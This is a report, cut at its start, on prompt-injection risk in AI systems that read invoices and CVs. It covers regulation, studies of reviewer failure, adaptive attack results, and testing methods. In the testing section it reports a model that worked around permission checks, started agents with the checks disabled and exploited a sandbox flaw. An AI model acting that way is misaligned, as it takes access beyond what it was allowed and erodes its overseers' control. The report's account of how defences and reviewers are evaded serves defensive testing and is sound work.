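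Article 14 of the EU's AI Act adds design requirements for high-risk systems, which include software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The developer must make it possible for the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The developer must also enable them to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough.

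These duties don't apply yet. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes a new timetable for uses that include employment. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date is for listed uses such as recruitment, and the second is for AI built into regulated products.

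### The UK's different approach

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with rules that took effect on 5 February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general ban with exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or trade union membership, which a CV can easily reveal.

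The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (March 2026) states that a person involved in a decision should review it before it takes effect, consider the relevant data, understand the system's limitations, and have the authority to change the outcome. The ICO expects this for every decision about a person and considers occasional spot checks insufficient. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, because that happens long before anyone decides a particular case. In the ICO's example of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee's lateness, and a manager reviews the data before deciding whether to issue a warning.

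The guidance could still change, because the ICO's November 2026 report *AdTech 3.0* described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

This standard conflicts with selective review. A company may sensibly check 300 of its 10,000 payments, but an employer that reads 30 of 200 CVs has probably made automated decisions about the other 170 applicants. In the UK, the employer can either read every CV or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the required safeguards, which means telling applicants how it reached the decision and letting them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO gives employers one month to act on a request, or up to three months if it is complex or the person has made several.

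### Whom these rules protect

Legislators wrote these rules to protect the person being judged, not to defend against manipulation. The CJEU describes Article 22's purpose as protecting individuals from the risks of automated processing of their data. The AI Act covers resistance to manipulated inputs separately, in Article 15. A false invoice from a company usually falls outside Article 22, because paying it isn't a decision about an individual.

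The difference matters most in hiring. An applicant who gets an interview through hidden text has no reason to contest the result. An honest applicant who loses that interview can ask a person to reconsider, but the reviewer will examine the honest applicant's CV and may find that the model scored it correctly. The reviewer has no reason to open the other applicant's file, which contains the manipulation. To catch it, an employer has to check successful applicants as well as the rejected ones who complain.

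## How well reviewers catch a manipulated decision

OWASP calls the layer that checks a model's output "the final checkpoint" and lists four weaknesses of using human reviewers there. Human review costs more and takes longer than an automated check. Reviewers can suffer from approval fatigue, and some lack the expertise to judge what they see. People who only confirm actions also lose track of the task, much as the driver of a self-driving car may react slowly when they suddenly have to take over.

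OWASP doesn't give figures for these weaknesses. Researchers have measured several of them, but mostly by testing whether people correct an AI's ordinary mistakes. A company whose AI reads untrusted documents also needs to know whether people notice when a document has steered the AI, and far fewer studies test that.

### Approving one request after another

Much of the usage data on approval fatigue comes from coding agents, which often ask for permission. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked before it changed a file or ran most commands. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August, the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, so they don't approve everything, although they may reject a plan simply because they want something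 different.

These rates don't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless. To measure attention, someone has to insert a request that a careful person would refuse, and Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a model called a classifier judges each action instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The two sets of results overlap as follows:

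| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column shows how much a person adds once the classifier is in place. Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's. Many of the commands that got past the classifier were probably hard for people to spot too.

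Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop fits approval fatigue, but even the early rate is low. Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command couldn't damage anything they owned, so they may have been less careful than people working on their own projects. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful.

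Many users respond to frequent permission requests by switching them off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and judged that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, for instance showing a command but not the files it would affect. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit rather than growing trust, and software that infers a user's preferences from past approvals could get them wrong.

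Experienced users may shift their attention from approving each action to watching the agent work. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Interrupting can stop a long task from going wrong, but it comes too late to prevent a payment or a file leak.

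One remedy is to ask users for permission less often. A sandbox confines the agent to certain folders and approved internet addresses, and the agent asks only when it needs to go beyond them. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported that sandboxing had cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. That figure doesn't show whether users judged the remaining requests more carefully.

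An experiment with 113 people who weren't programmers suggests that reviewers may approve actions that go beyond what the user asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, everyone supervised the same 18 simulated actions, seven of which were excessive in this way. One group approved or blocked each action separately. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The second group saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but its rate of blocking excessive actions was 20 percentage points lower. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in their group.

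The experiment shows that people can approve excessive actions long before they have seen hundreds of prompts. The two groups differed in more than the number of requests, so the results don't establish that asking less often made people less careful.

### Following a wrong recommendation

Before language models existed, psychologists studied *automation bias* in pilots and in people who monitor industrial equipment. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found it in experts as well as beginners and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

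Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington tested this in hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, they gave 528 people a job description and five CVs, and four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were similarly qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention. Anyone who rejected the fifth candidate therefore had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other. The analysis covered 1,526 of these exercises across 16 occupations.

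For high-status jobs, participants without AI advice chose a majority of White candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the simulated AI recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. When the AI was less biased and favoured White candidates about 74% of the time, participants favoured them 75% of the time. The recommendations influenced even participants who rated them as poor.

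The main candidates were equally good, so participants had little reason to resist the AI's recommendation. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would follow an AI that recommended someone obviously unsuitable. It does resemble a common form of manipulation, in which hidden text in a CV lifts one applicant above others who are about as good. Reviewers are unlikely to catch this from the ranking alone, because any order of similar candidates looks reasonable.

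Better AI can make reviewers less attentive. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a study that found recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI than with a higher-quality one, and with the higher-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced recruiters. A company that improves its AI may therefore get less from its reviewers, because they have fewer errors to keep them alert.

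People can also make results worse by overruling a good recommendation. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, cites a study of 15 service-sector firms that used a job test. Where managers made more exceptions to the test's recommendations, the people they hired did worse on average. This is a correlation and the test wasn't a language model, but it means that a company judging its reviewers has to know which of their disagreements with the system were right, not just how often they disagreed.

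In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced work with a silent defect, meaning one that caused no visible failure. Some participants ran only general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. Those who missed it were often highly confident, so confidence was a poor guide to whether a review had worked.

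### Noticing an AI that a document has steered

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct test. The researchers recruited 303 people online, most of them frequent users of AI, and gave each person three of nine realistic tasks with an AI assistant that the researchers had compromised. In one task, the participant chose the best candidate from a set of CVs, one of which contained a hidden prompt that changed the ranking. In another, a tampered questionnaire distorted a medical report. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants neutrally whether anything in the assistant's output had seemed unusual.

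With only a general warning at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure". Across the study, 2.7% correctly described the attack. Participants rated the medical task as the most dangerous, but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it. Before starting, about three quarters said they were confident they could spot problems with AI.

Technical expertise didn't help. With the general warning, 6.8% of people with advanced technical experience noticed something, compared with 9.6% of the others. Li and colleagues call this an "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts examine the quality of the work while trusting the process behind it. That is possible, but the percentages represent only about five experts and eleven others. This is reasonable evidence that expertise gives no large advantage, but weak evidence that it does harm.

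Li and colleagues encouraged participants to concentrate on their tasks, but nobody asked them to look for manipulation. The experiment is closer to ordinary use, where a recruiter wants a shortlist and assumes that the tool works. These figures therefore don't measure how often a trained reviewer would catch manipulation.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested people whose only job was to approve or refuse an agent's actions. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A supplier's note contains an injection that makes the agent copy the full invoice data into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so the request alone gives no reason to refuse.

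Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious. Each volunteer saw one of four versions of the approval screen:

| What the screen showed | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
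| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence. Organising it may have helped further, but the comparison between the last two rows is uncertain. The adjusted difference favoured the organised version by 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 malicious requests with either version.

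Even with the worst screen, volunteers did much better than the participants in Li and colleagues' study, who mostly noticed nothing. The two studies measured different things, but the volunteers also knew that their job was to judge requests, and half of those requests were malicious. Real reviewers might see one malicious request in a hundred. At the best screen's rates, a reviewer handling 1,000 requests would refuse about 8 of the 10 malicious ones and about 140 of the 990 legitimate ones, so only about one refusal in 20 would stop an attack. Reviewers would probably start refusing less, and would then miss more attacks.

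Reviewers also can't respond to an action they don't see. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a scenario in which a marketing email makes an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary. The summary looks normal, and only someone who opened the inbox would find the missing message.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people completed eight tasks on manipulative web pages by themselves and eight while overseeing an agent. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and took mental effort. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people received advice from AI advisers that the researchers had designed to manipulate them. In the financial scenarios, 79% to 87% found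 the advisers helpful, and 13% to 29% mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked.

### How far results on ordinary errors carry over

Evidence on whether reviewers notice that an AI has been manipulated comes mainly from two experiments with fewer than 400 participants in total, none of whom were reviewing real cases for an employer. The larger literature on ordinary errors is a better guide to when reviewers will fail than to when they will succeed. If tired reviewers approve a blatantly dangerous command, they will probably also approve one that an attacker has disguised. A good record with ordinary errors is less informative, because an attacker chooses which error the reviewer sees. For example, a clerk may catch nine in ten amounts that a model has misread because most of them are wildly wrong, yet miss every false invoice if fraudsters keep the amounts plausible.

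An amount that the model has misread usually conflicts with the rest of the invoice, but a fraudster can use the covering email to explain away a false amount. Reviewers also learn a model's usual mistakes by seeing them often, but most reviewers will see few attacks and may never find out which ones they missed.

However, a reviewer can undo the effect of manipulation without noticing it. A recruiter who ranks the visible CVs without seeing the model's scores isn't influenced by hidden text and may reach a fair decision. Li and colleagues measured whether people noticed something odd, so their 8.6% doesn't show how many would have made the right choice. Methods that make people judge the evidence for themselves may therefore work against manipulation, even if researchers have tested them only on ordinary errors. They work only if the evidence is sound, because a false degree listed on a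 visible CV can fool both the recruiter and the model.

### Does a human reviewer make a flawed system look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that requiring human review can do harm. Green wrote that the evidence suggests people can't do what the policies ask of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Yet the policies make it acceptable to adopt flawed algorithms, because a person is supposedly there to catch the errors. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software supplier can blame that person.

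Anthropic's 13.6% and Li and colleagues' 8.6% support the first step for the kinds of review tested. These experiments didn't examine the second step, which is about how institutions behave. For example, an employer that knows hidden text can change a CV screener's ranking might buy the product anyway because a recruiter approves each shortlist. If the recruiter has a few seconds per applicant, the approval adds little protection but lets the employer blame the recruiter for a bad shortlist.

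Human review has purposes besides catching errors. OWASP says it provides accountability, handles ambiguous decisions with serious consequences, and can bring in context that the software lacks. A rejected applicant can give a person evidence that wasn't in the CV and ask them to reconsider. When an action can't be undone, even a modest chance of stopping it may be worth a short delay.

This reply justifies keeping people involved but not relying on them to detect manipulation, since an applicant who gained from hidden text won't appeal. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* similarly treats a nominal human reviewer in a hiring system as weak evidence of safety unless that person has the time, authority and information to correct the system.

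Green would still let people take part in decisions, but he wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption. Private companies rarely face public review, but before they count human review as a safeguard, they can still measure how many bad cases their reviewers catch.

### What might make review work better

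Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways to make people think before accepting AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), a study of 199 people. Participants had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, wait for the advice, or ask for it. Together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than showing the advice with an explanation did. The wrong advice came from ordinary errors, not manipulation. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that lets reviewers choose their own tools may lose the benefit. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends hiring experiments that compare people working alone with people who see a prediction, with or without a rationale linked to evidence. The experiments would also record how long decisions take and how serious the remaining errors are.

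Airport security tests screeners by planting known bad cases. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many they find. Anthropic's experiment did much the same with commands, changing only the displayed text so that an approval could do no harm. OWASP recommends testing reviewers with false urgency, long runs of routine approvals, and small steps that gradually make a risky action seem normal.

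A small number of planted cases gives only a rough measurement. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, the observed rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%. The cases also have to resemble real attacks, because a reviewer who catches invoices with absurd totals may still miss plausible ones.

Rotating reviewers might help, because the share of dangerous commands they caught in Anthropic's study fell from 17% to 5% as they handled more requests. However, Anthropic didn't test rotation, and the people who reached 50 requests may have differed from those who didn't. If rotation can do no better than the early rate, a company would still miss five out of six dangerous commands. Rotation could also remove the person who knows the supplier or the job.

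Li and colleagues compared the warning at the start with a reminder beside every answer and an alert that interrupted the user when the output looked suspicious. With the warning at the start, 8.6% of participants noticed something, compared with 20% with the reminder and 25% with the alert. The reminder and the alert probably helped, but their results are too close to rank because the published percentages are based on 60 people each. Elsewhere the paper describes three groups of about 100, and it doesn't explain the difference. Even with the alert, three quarters of participants noticed nothing, and the alert depends on software recognising suspicious output.

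Wilson and colleagues had some participants take a test of unconscious racial associations before they screened CVs. This appeared to raise the selection of candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. Such a test draws attention to one known bias but gives recruiters no reason to suspect hidden text that promotes a particular applicant.

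Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitoring software behind their best screen on its own. The software records where each file's contents came from. When it blocked forbidden or unclear actions without asking anyone, one agent carried out 6 harmful actions instead of 52 in 120 attacked runs, and completed 100 harmless tasks out of 120 instead of 104. They suggest asking a person only when the software lacks the evidence to decide, and telling that person what evidence is missing. The software needs a complete record of the agent's actions. When part of the record was missing, blocking every unclear case cut the completion rate for harmless tasks to 77%.

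Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the documents or the agent's explanations, so an injected document can't influence it directly. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic says the classifier doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

Neither kind of software can check whether a CV deserves its score, so someone still has to read the CV, preferably before seeing the score.

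## Testing whether the safeguards hold together

The person who approves an AI system before it reads a company's invoices or CVs may receive separate test results for the permissions, the injection filter and the human review. They also need to know how much harm a hostile document could still do at each sink if it gets past several safeguards at once. Two tests can answer most of that question, one that assumes an attacker already controls the model and one that measures how hard it is to gain that control.

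### Assume that the attacker controls the model

For the first test, the tester runs a copy of the system with dummy accounts and replaces the model with a script whose output the tester chooses. Everything downstream of the model, including the policy checks, running totals and approval screens, stays as it will be in live use. For each sink, the script produces the worst output the system permits, and the tester records what reaches the sink. This applies David C's advice to consider what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. Alhindi's scripted attack on the seL4 agent was a test of this kind.

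The tester should first try forbidden outputs to confirm that the code blocks them, but testing permitted outputs can reveal more. Suppose an invoice system can pay only accounts on file, with limits of £500 per payment without separate approval and £2,000 a month per supplier. A test script orders a £40,000 payment, which fails. It then pays every supplier £500 at a time until the software stops it. With 60 suppliers on file, £120,000 leaves the company, although every limit worked as designed. A single dishonest supplier would get only £2,000 of that, and the company could probably recover most of the rest, but it might miss its payroll in the meantime. A cap on total unreviewed payments would fix this.

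| Sink | What the script does | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's bank details | Requests a new account for every supplier | The payment software refuses every request |
| Outgoing web requests | Adds a made-up account number to requests to every approved address | The number never leaves, even through a service that forwards requests |
| Approval request | Gives the most reassuring reason it can | The clerk's screen still shows the true amount and the missing order |
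| CV score | Gives one weak applicant 100 and everyone else 0 | A person reads the CVs before the company rejects anyone |

No rule can block the score in the last row, because 100 is a permitted output. When the system outputs a score, the test therefore shows whether any later step uses other evidence. When the system extracts fields instead, the test shows whether the software rejects a claim whose supporting quotation isn't in the CV.

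In a design such as CaMeL or FIDES, the tester should first replace the model that reads documents, because hostile documents reach that model directly. Replacing the planner tests more than those designs guarantee, but it is worth doing because models sometimes get around controls without any attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around broken permission checks during internal use. Very rarely, it started other agents with the checks switched off. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored and thinks the model was trying to finish the user's task. An outside tester also saw it exploit a sandbox flaw to read files it should not have reached. The script that replaces the model should therefore try to disable the checks and use every credential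 it can reach, as well as the tools the developer meant the model to have.

This test measures how bad a successful attack could be, but not how likely one is. It also covers only the outputs the tester thought of.

### Test with attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a defence on a fixed list of old attacks, which its designers may already have used to build it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 12 published defences with attacks tuned to each one. The defences relied on special prompts, extra training, filters or a signal kept secret from the attacker. Some attacks came from software that proposed an attack, scored the result and tried again. Others came from a competition with more than 500 participants.

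The attack software succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the originally reported success rates were near zero for most of them. Spotlighting let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo but more than 95% of the adapted ones. The most resistant filter, PIGuard, let through 71%. Keeping a defence secret helped only a little. Against one that relied on secrecy, the software succeeded 76% of the time without details of how the defence worked and 95% with them. On a smaller set of cases, the software succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every case. Passing automated attack tests is therefore not enough for sign-off.

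These rates are closer to a worst case than a forecast. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers ample computing power and, for the filters, a confidence score after each attempt. A fraudster who emails an invoice would usually be unable to see the score or what the model did. All 12 defences depend on how a model responds to text, so the study is not evidence that payment caps or information-flow rules would fail in the same way.

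Attackers had less help in Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes a simulated email assistant that 839 people tried to manipulate over two rounds. Participants wrote emails that the assistant might retrieve when its user asked an ordinary question. To succeed, an email had to get past the defences and make the assistant send a message with the right recipient and contents. Participants knew which defences they faced and learned which steps each email had passed, but they never saw the assistant's replies, its system prompt or the exact names of its tools.

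In the first round, about 3,000 of 371,000 submissions (0.8%) succeeded. A much larger share of teams succeeded. The table gives the results for the most complex task with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. In this task, the email had to make the assistant extract a figure from another message.

| Defence | Teams that eventually succeeded, of those that tried |
|---|---|
| Text classifier (Microsoft's Prompt Shield) | 60% |
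| Spotlighting | 53% |
| TaskTracker, which looks for a change of task in a model's internal states | 44% |
| A language model asked to judge whether the email is an attack | 32% |
| All of them together | 17% |

Across all tasks, teams that beat the classifier had first failed 89 times on average, and teams that beat the judge had failed 506 times. The number of failures varied widely between teams, and the averages leave out teams that gave up. In the second round, nobody got past the full set of improved defences with GPT-4o-mini. That is encouraging, but the round was shorter and drew a quarter as many submissions, and the organisers changed so many things at once that they can't tell which change helped.

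A model's measured resistance to prompt injection depends heavily on which attacks are used to test it. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, failed against 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, 32% of attacks replayed from LLMail-Inject, and 96% of attacks that Nasr and colleagues adapted to it. The tasks also differed, so the attackers' skill may not explain the whole gap.

A company that runs its own test should tell the attackers how the defences work, let them try repeatedly, and record both how many attackers succeed and how many attempts succeed. The team should include someone who knows the trade, such as a fraud investigator for invoices or a recruiter for CVs. Nasr and colleagues also found that using models to judge whether an attack worked is unreliable, so the tester should check the sink itself, for example by checking whether the dummy bank account received the money.

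### How to read published attack rates

Developers now publish some injection results for their models. Anthropic reported very low rates of successful injection for Claude Opus 5, which it released in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on its browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. VentureBeat reported that rates for the older Opus 4.6 varied much more, depending on what the model was doing. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* and *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)* list independent scores on the LivePI benchmark for five models from the spring of 2026.

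| Model | What the test covered | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Controlling a computer screen, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% |
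| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, by the 200th attempt, with safeguards on | 57.1% |
| Five models, including Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | LivePI, all channels | 10.7% to 29.6% |
| The same five models | LivePI, group chat only, 15 cases | 100% for each |

The same model can therefore have a rate of 0% or 79%, depending on the task and the number of attempts. An average can also hide a channel that always fails, as the two LivePI rows show. The person signing off should look for a test that resembles the company's own system in its task, its safeguards and the way outside text arrives. For a system that reads documents, only results for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content are relevant. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that these attacks worked more often on GPT-5.6 than attacks typed into the chat, which rarely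 worked.

Companies also test different things, so their headline rates are hard to compare. In June 2026 VentureBeat found that Anthropic had tested Opus 4.8 in four settings and reported results for repeated attempts. OpenAI had published one score for GPT-5.5, against known attacks in a single setting, and Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3.x.

It also matters whether a success rate counts attacks or environments. In an older browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against its improved safeguards. If there had been 25 environments, that would be 35 successes in 2,500 attacks. All 35 could have happened in one environment, or the attacker could have succeeded at least once in all 25.

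Even a test that finds no failures does not rule them out. If the true failure rate in similar scenarios were 2.3%, a test of 129 scenarios would still find none about 5% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that observing no failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

A model can also improve on one measure while getting worse on another. Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark. In a separate behavioural audit, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. A fraudulent covering email might contain such a claim.

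### What happens when an attacker tries again

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

To keep the attacker's chance below 5% over 100 attempts, the rate per attempt would have to be about 0.05%.

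Real attempts are not independent. At 17.8% per attempt, the formula predicts that attacks on Opus 4.6 would reach a 79% success rate after eight attempts, but in the test that took up to 200. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others. The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance next time. Measured success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts are therefore more useful than a calculation from a single rate.

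A company can also limit the number of attempts, for example by accepting one application per person for each vacancy, or invoices only from registered suppliers. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker limited to five attempts has a 4.9% chance of succeeding at least once. The limit is less useful if attackers can buy the same screening product and practise on their own copy.

Anthropic points out in its card that one attacker could also send the same email to a thousand inboxes. With a 1% success rate, there would be ten victims on average. But if all thousand people use the same assistant, the same words reach the same model each time, so the actual number could be close to zero or close to a thousand.

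### Why several layers can miss the same attack

Suppose a filter misses 10% of hostile invoices, the model follows 10% of those it reads, and the clerk who reviews the payments misses 20%. Multiplying these rates gives

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 0.2%

so 20 of every 10,000 hostile invoices would get paid. The multiplication assumes that the clerk does as well on invoices that fooled the model as on any others. But an invoice may fool the model because it gives a believable reason for a wrong amount, and the clerk may believe that reason too. If the clerk misses 90% of the invoices that get that far, the result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9%, or 90 invoices. In the worst case, all three safeguards miss the same invoices and 10% get paid, although each safeguard's own miss rate is the same as before.

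Abdelnabi and colleagues provide data on how much real detectors overlap, from running several on 25,323 first-round attacks that had made the assistant call its email tool. The middle column below shows what the detectors' combined miss rate would be if they were independent, calculated by multiplying their separate miss rates.

| Detectors used together | Expected to miss, if independent | Actually missed |
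|---|---|---|
| Text classifier and one version of TaskTracker | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| Two versions of TaskTracker | 2.8% | 7.3% |
| Text classifier and both versions of TaskTracker | 1.1% | 4.4% |
| All three and the language-model judge | 0.007% | 0.2% |

Each added detector reduced the number of missed attacks, but by less than multiplying the detectors' miss rates would predict. The misses of the classifier and TaskTracker, which work differently, were nearly independent, while two versions of TaskTracker often missed the same attacks. All four detectors together missed about 50 attacks, compared with the two expected if their misses were independent. People's mistakes can also overlap with software's, as they did in Anthropic's study of permission requests.

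The sound method is to test the whole chain with the same attacks. Attacks that get past the filter go to the model, and those that also succeed against the model go to the reviewers, who aren't told which cases are hostile. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.2% of attacks get through the whole chain, the tester would need to run about 1,500 without a single success, and the result would apply only to similar attacks.

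### What to log and which failures to investigate

LLMail-Inject supports David C's advice to watch for failed tool calls. Among the first-round emails that no detector caught, 7,200 made the assistant call its email tool, but only about 3,000 of those calls had the recipient and contents the attack required. A company that looked only for completed attacks would have missed more than half of these calls.

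For each task, the log should record:

- each document the model read, and who supplied it
- the model's full input and output
- the versions of the model, prompt, tools and policies
- every tool call with its arguments, and whether the software allowed it
- what the reviewer saw, what they decided and how long they took

The agent must not be able to alter the log. Staff also need to limit who can read it and how long they keep it, since it will contain personal data. Text in a log is still untrusted, so a model that searches logs for attacks needs the same restrictions as one that reads the original documents.

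Some refused calls deserve attention the first time they happen, such as when an invoice reader tries to change bank details, call a function outside its task or put an account number in a web address. It has no reason to do any of these. Other refusals matter when they repeat, such as when calls use guessed tool names or when nearly identical documents from one sender each lead to a different refusal.

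Ordinary mistakes cause refusals too. If 2% of 10,000 honest invoices a month lead to a refused call, staff who investigate every refusal will have 200 false alarms a month. Grouping refusals by sender reduces the number of false alarms. An honest supplier with five invoices would have three or more refusals by chance in only about one in 13,000 cases. A supplier with an unusual invoice format could still fail every time, so the alert should hold that sender's payments until someone has checked the invoices, rather than block the supplier permanently. If a document turns out to be hostile, staff should also check whether its text reached saved memory or another agent.

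A manipulated CV produces none of these signals, because a score of 95 is a valid output. The company has to look for other evidence, such as hidden text or a gap between the model's ranking and a person's judgement of a random sample of CVs.

### When a change requires a new test

A sign-off applies to one combination of model, tools, data and reviewers. Changing one of these may not require every test again:

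| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model version, or a new model that takes over when the first can't answer | Adaptive attacks, and the compromised-model test if the new model can run code |
| A new tool, or a new definition of an existing one | Source-to-sink analysis and the compromised-model test |
| A new data source, or new people who can write to an old one | Source-to-sink analysis, data labels and adaptive attacks through that source |
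| A new prompt, filter or alert threshold | Adaptive attacks, and a count of the honest documents it blocks |
| More cases per reviewer, or a different approval screen | Planted cases for the reviewers |

The backup model in the first row is easy to overlook. When one of Fable 5.1's safety classifiers blocks a request, Anthropic's products can pass it to the older Opus 4.8, so Anthropic tested the two models together. A supplier may also update a model without the customer doing anything, so the company should stay on a fixed version where it can and ask for notice of changes.

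New attacks can make an old test result unreliable even if the company has changed nothing. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that OpenAI retrained the model behind its browser agent and strengthened other safeguards after its own testers found a new class of prompt injection. A company that uses such a product should repeat its adaptive tests after such an announcement and at fixed intervals in between.

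### When to refuse a use case

David C advises against using language models where the remaining risk is intolerable, but leaves the organisation to decide what it can tolerate. The compromised-model test can inform that decision. If the script can cause a loss that the organisation could not survive even once, and neither ordinary code nor an independent person can block it, a low attack rate does not justify approving the system.

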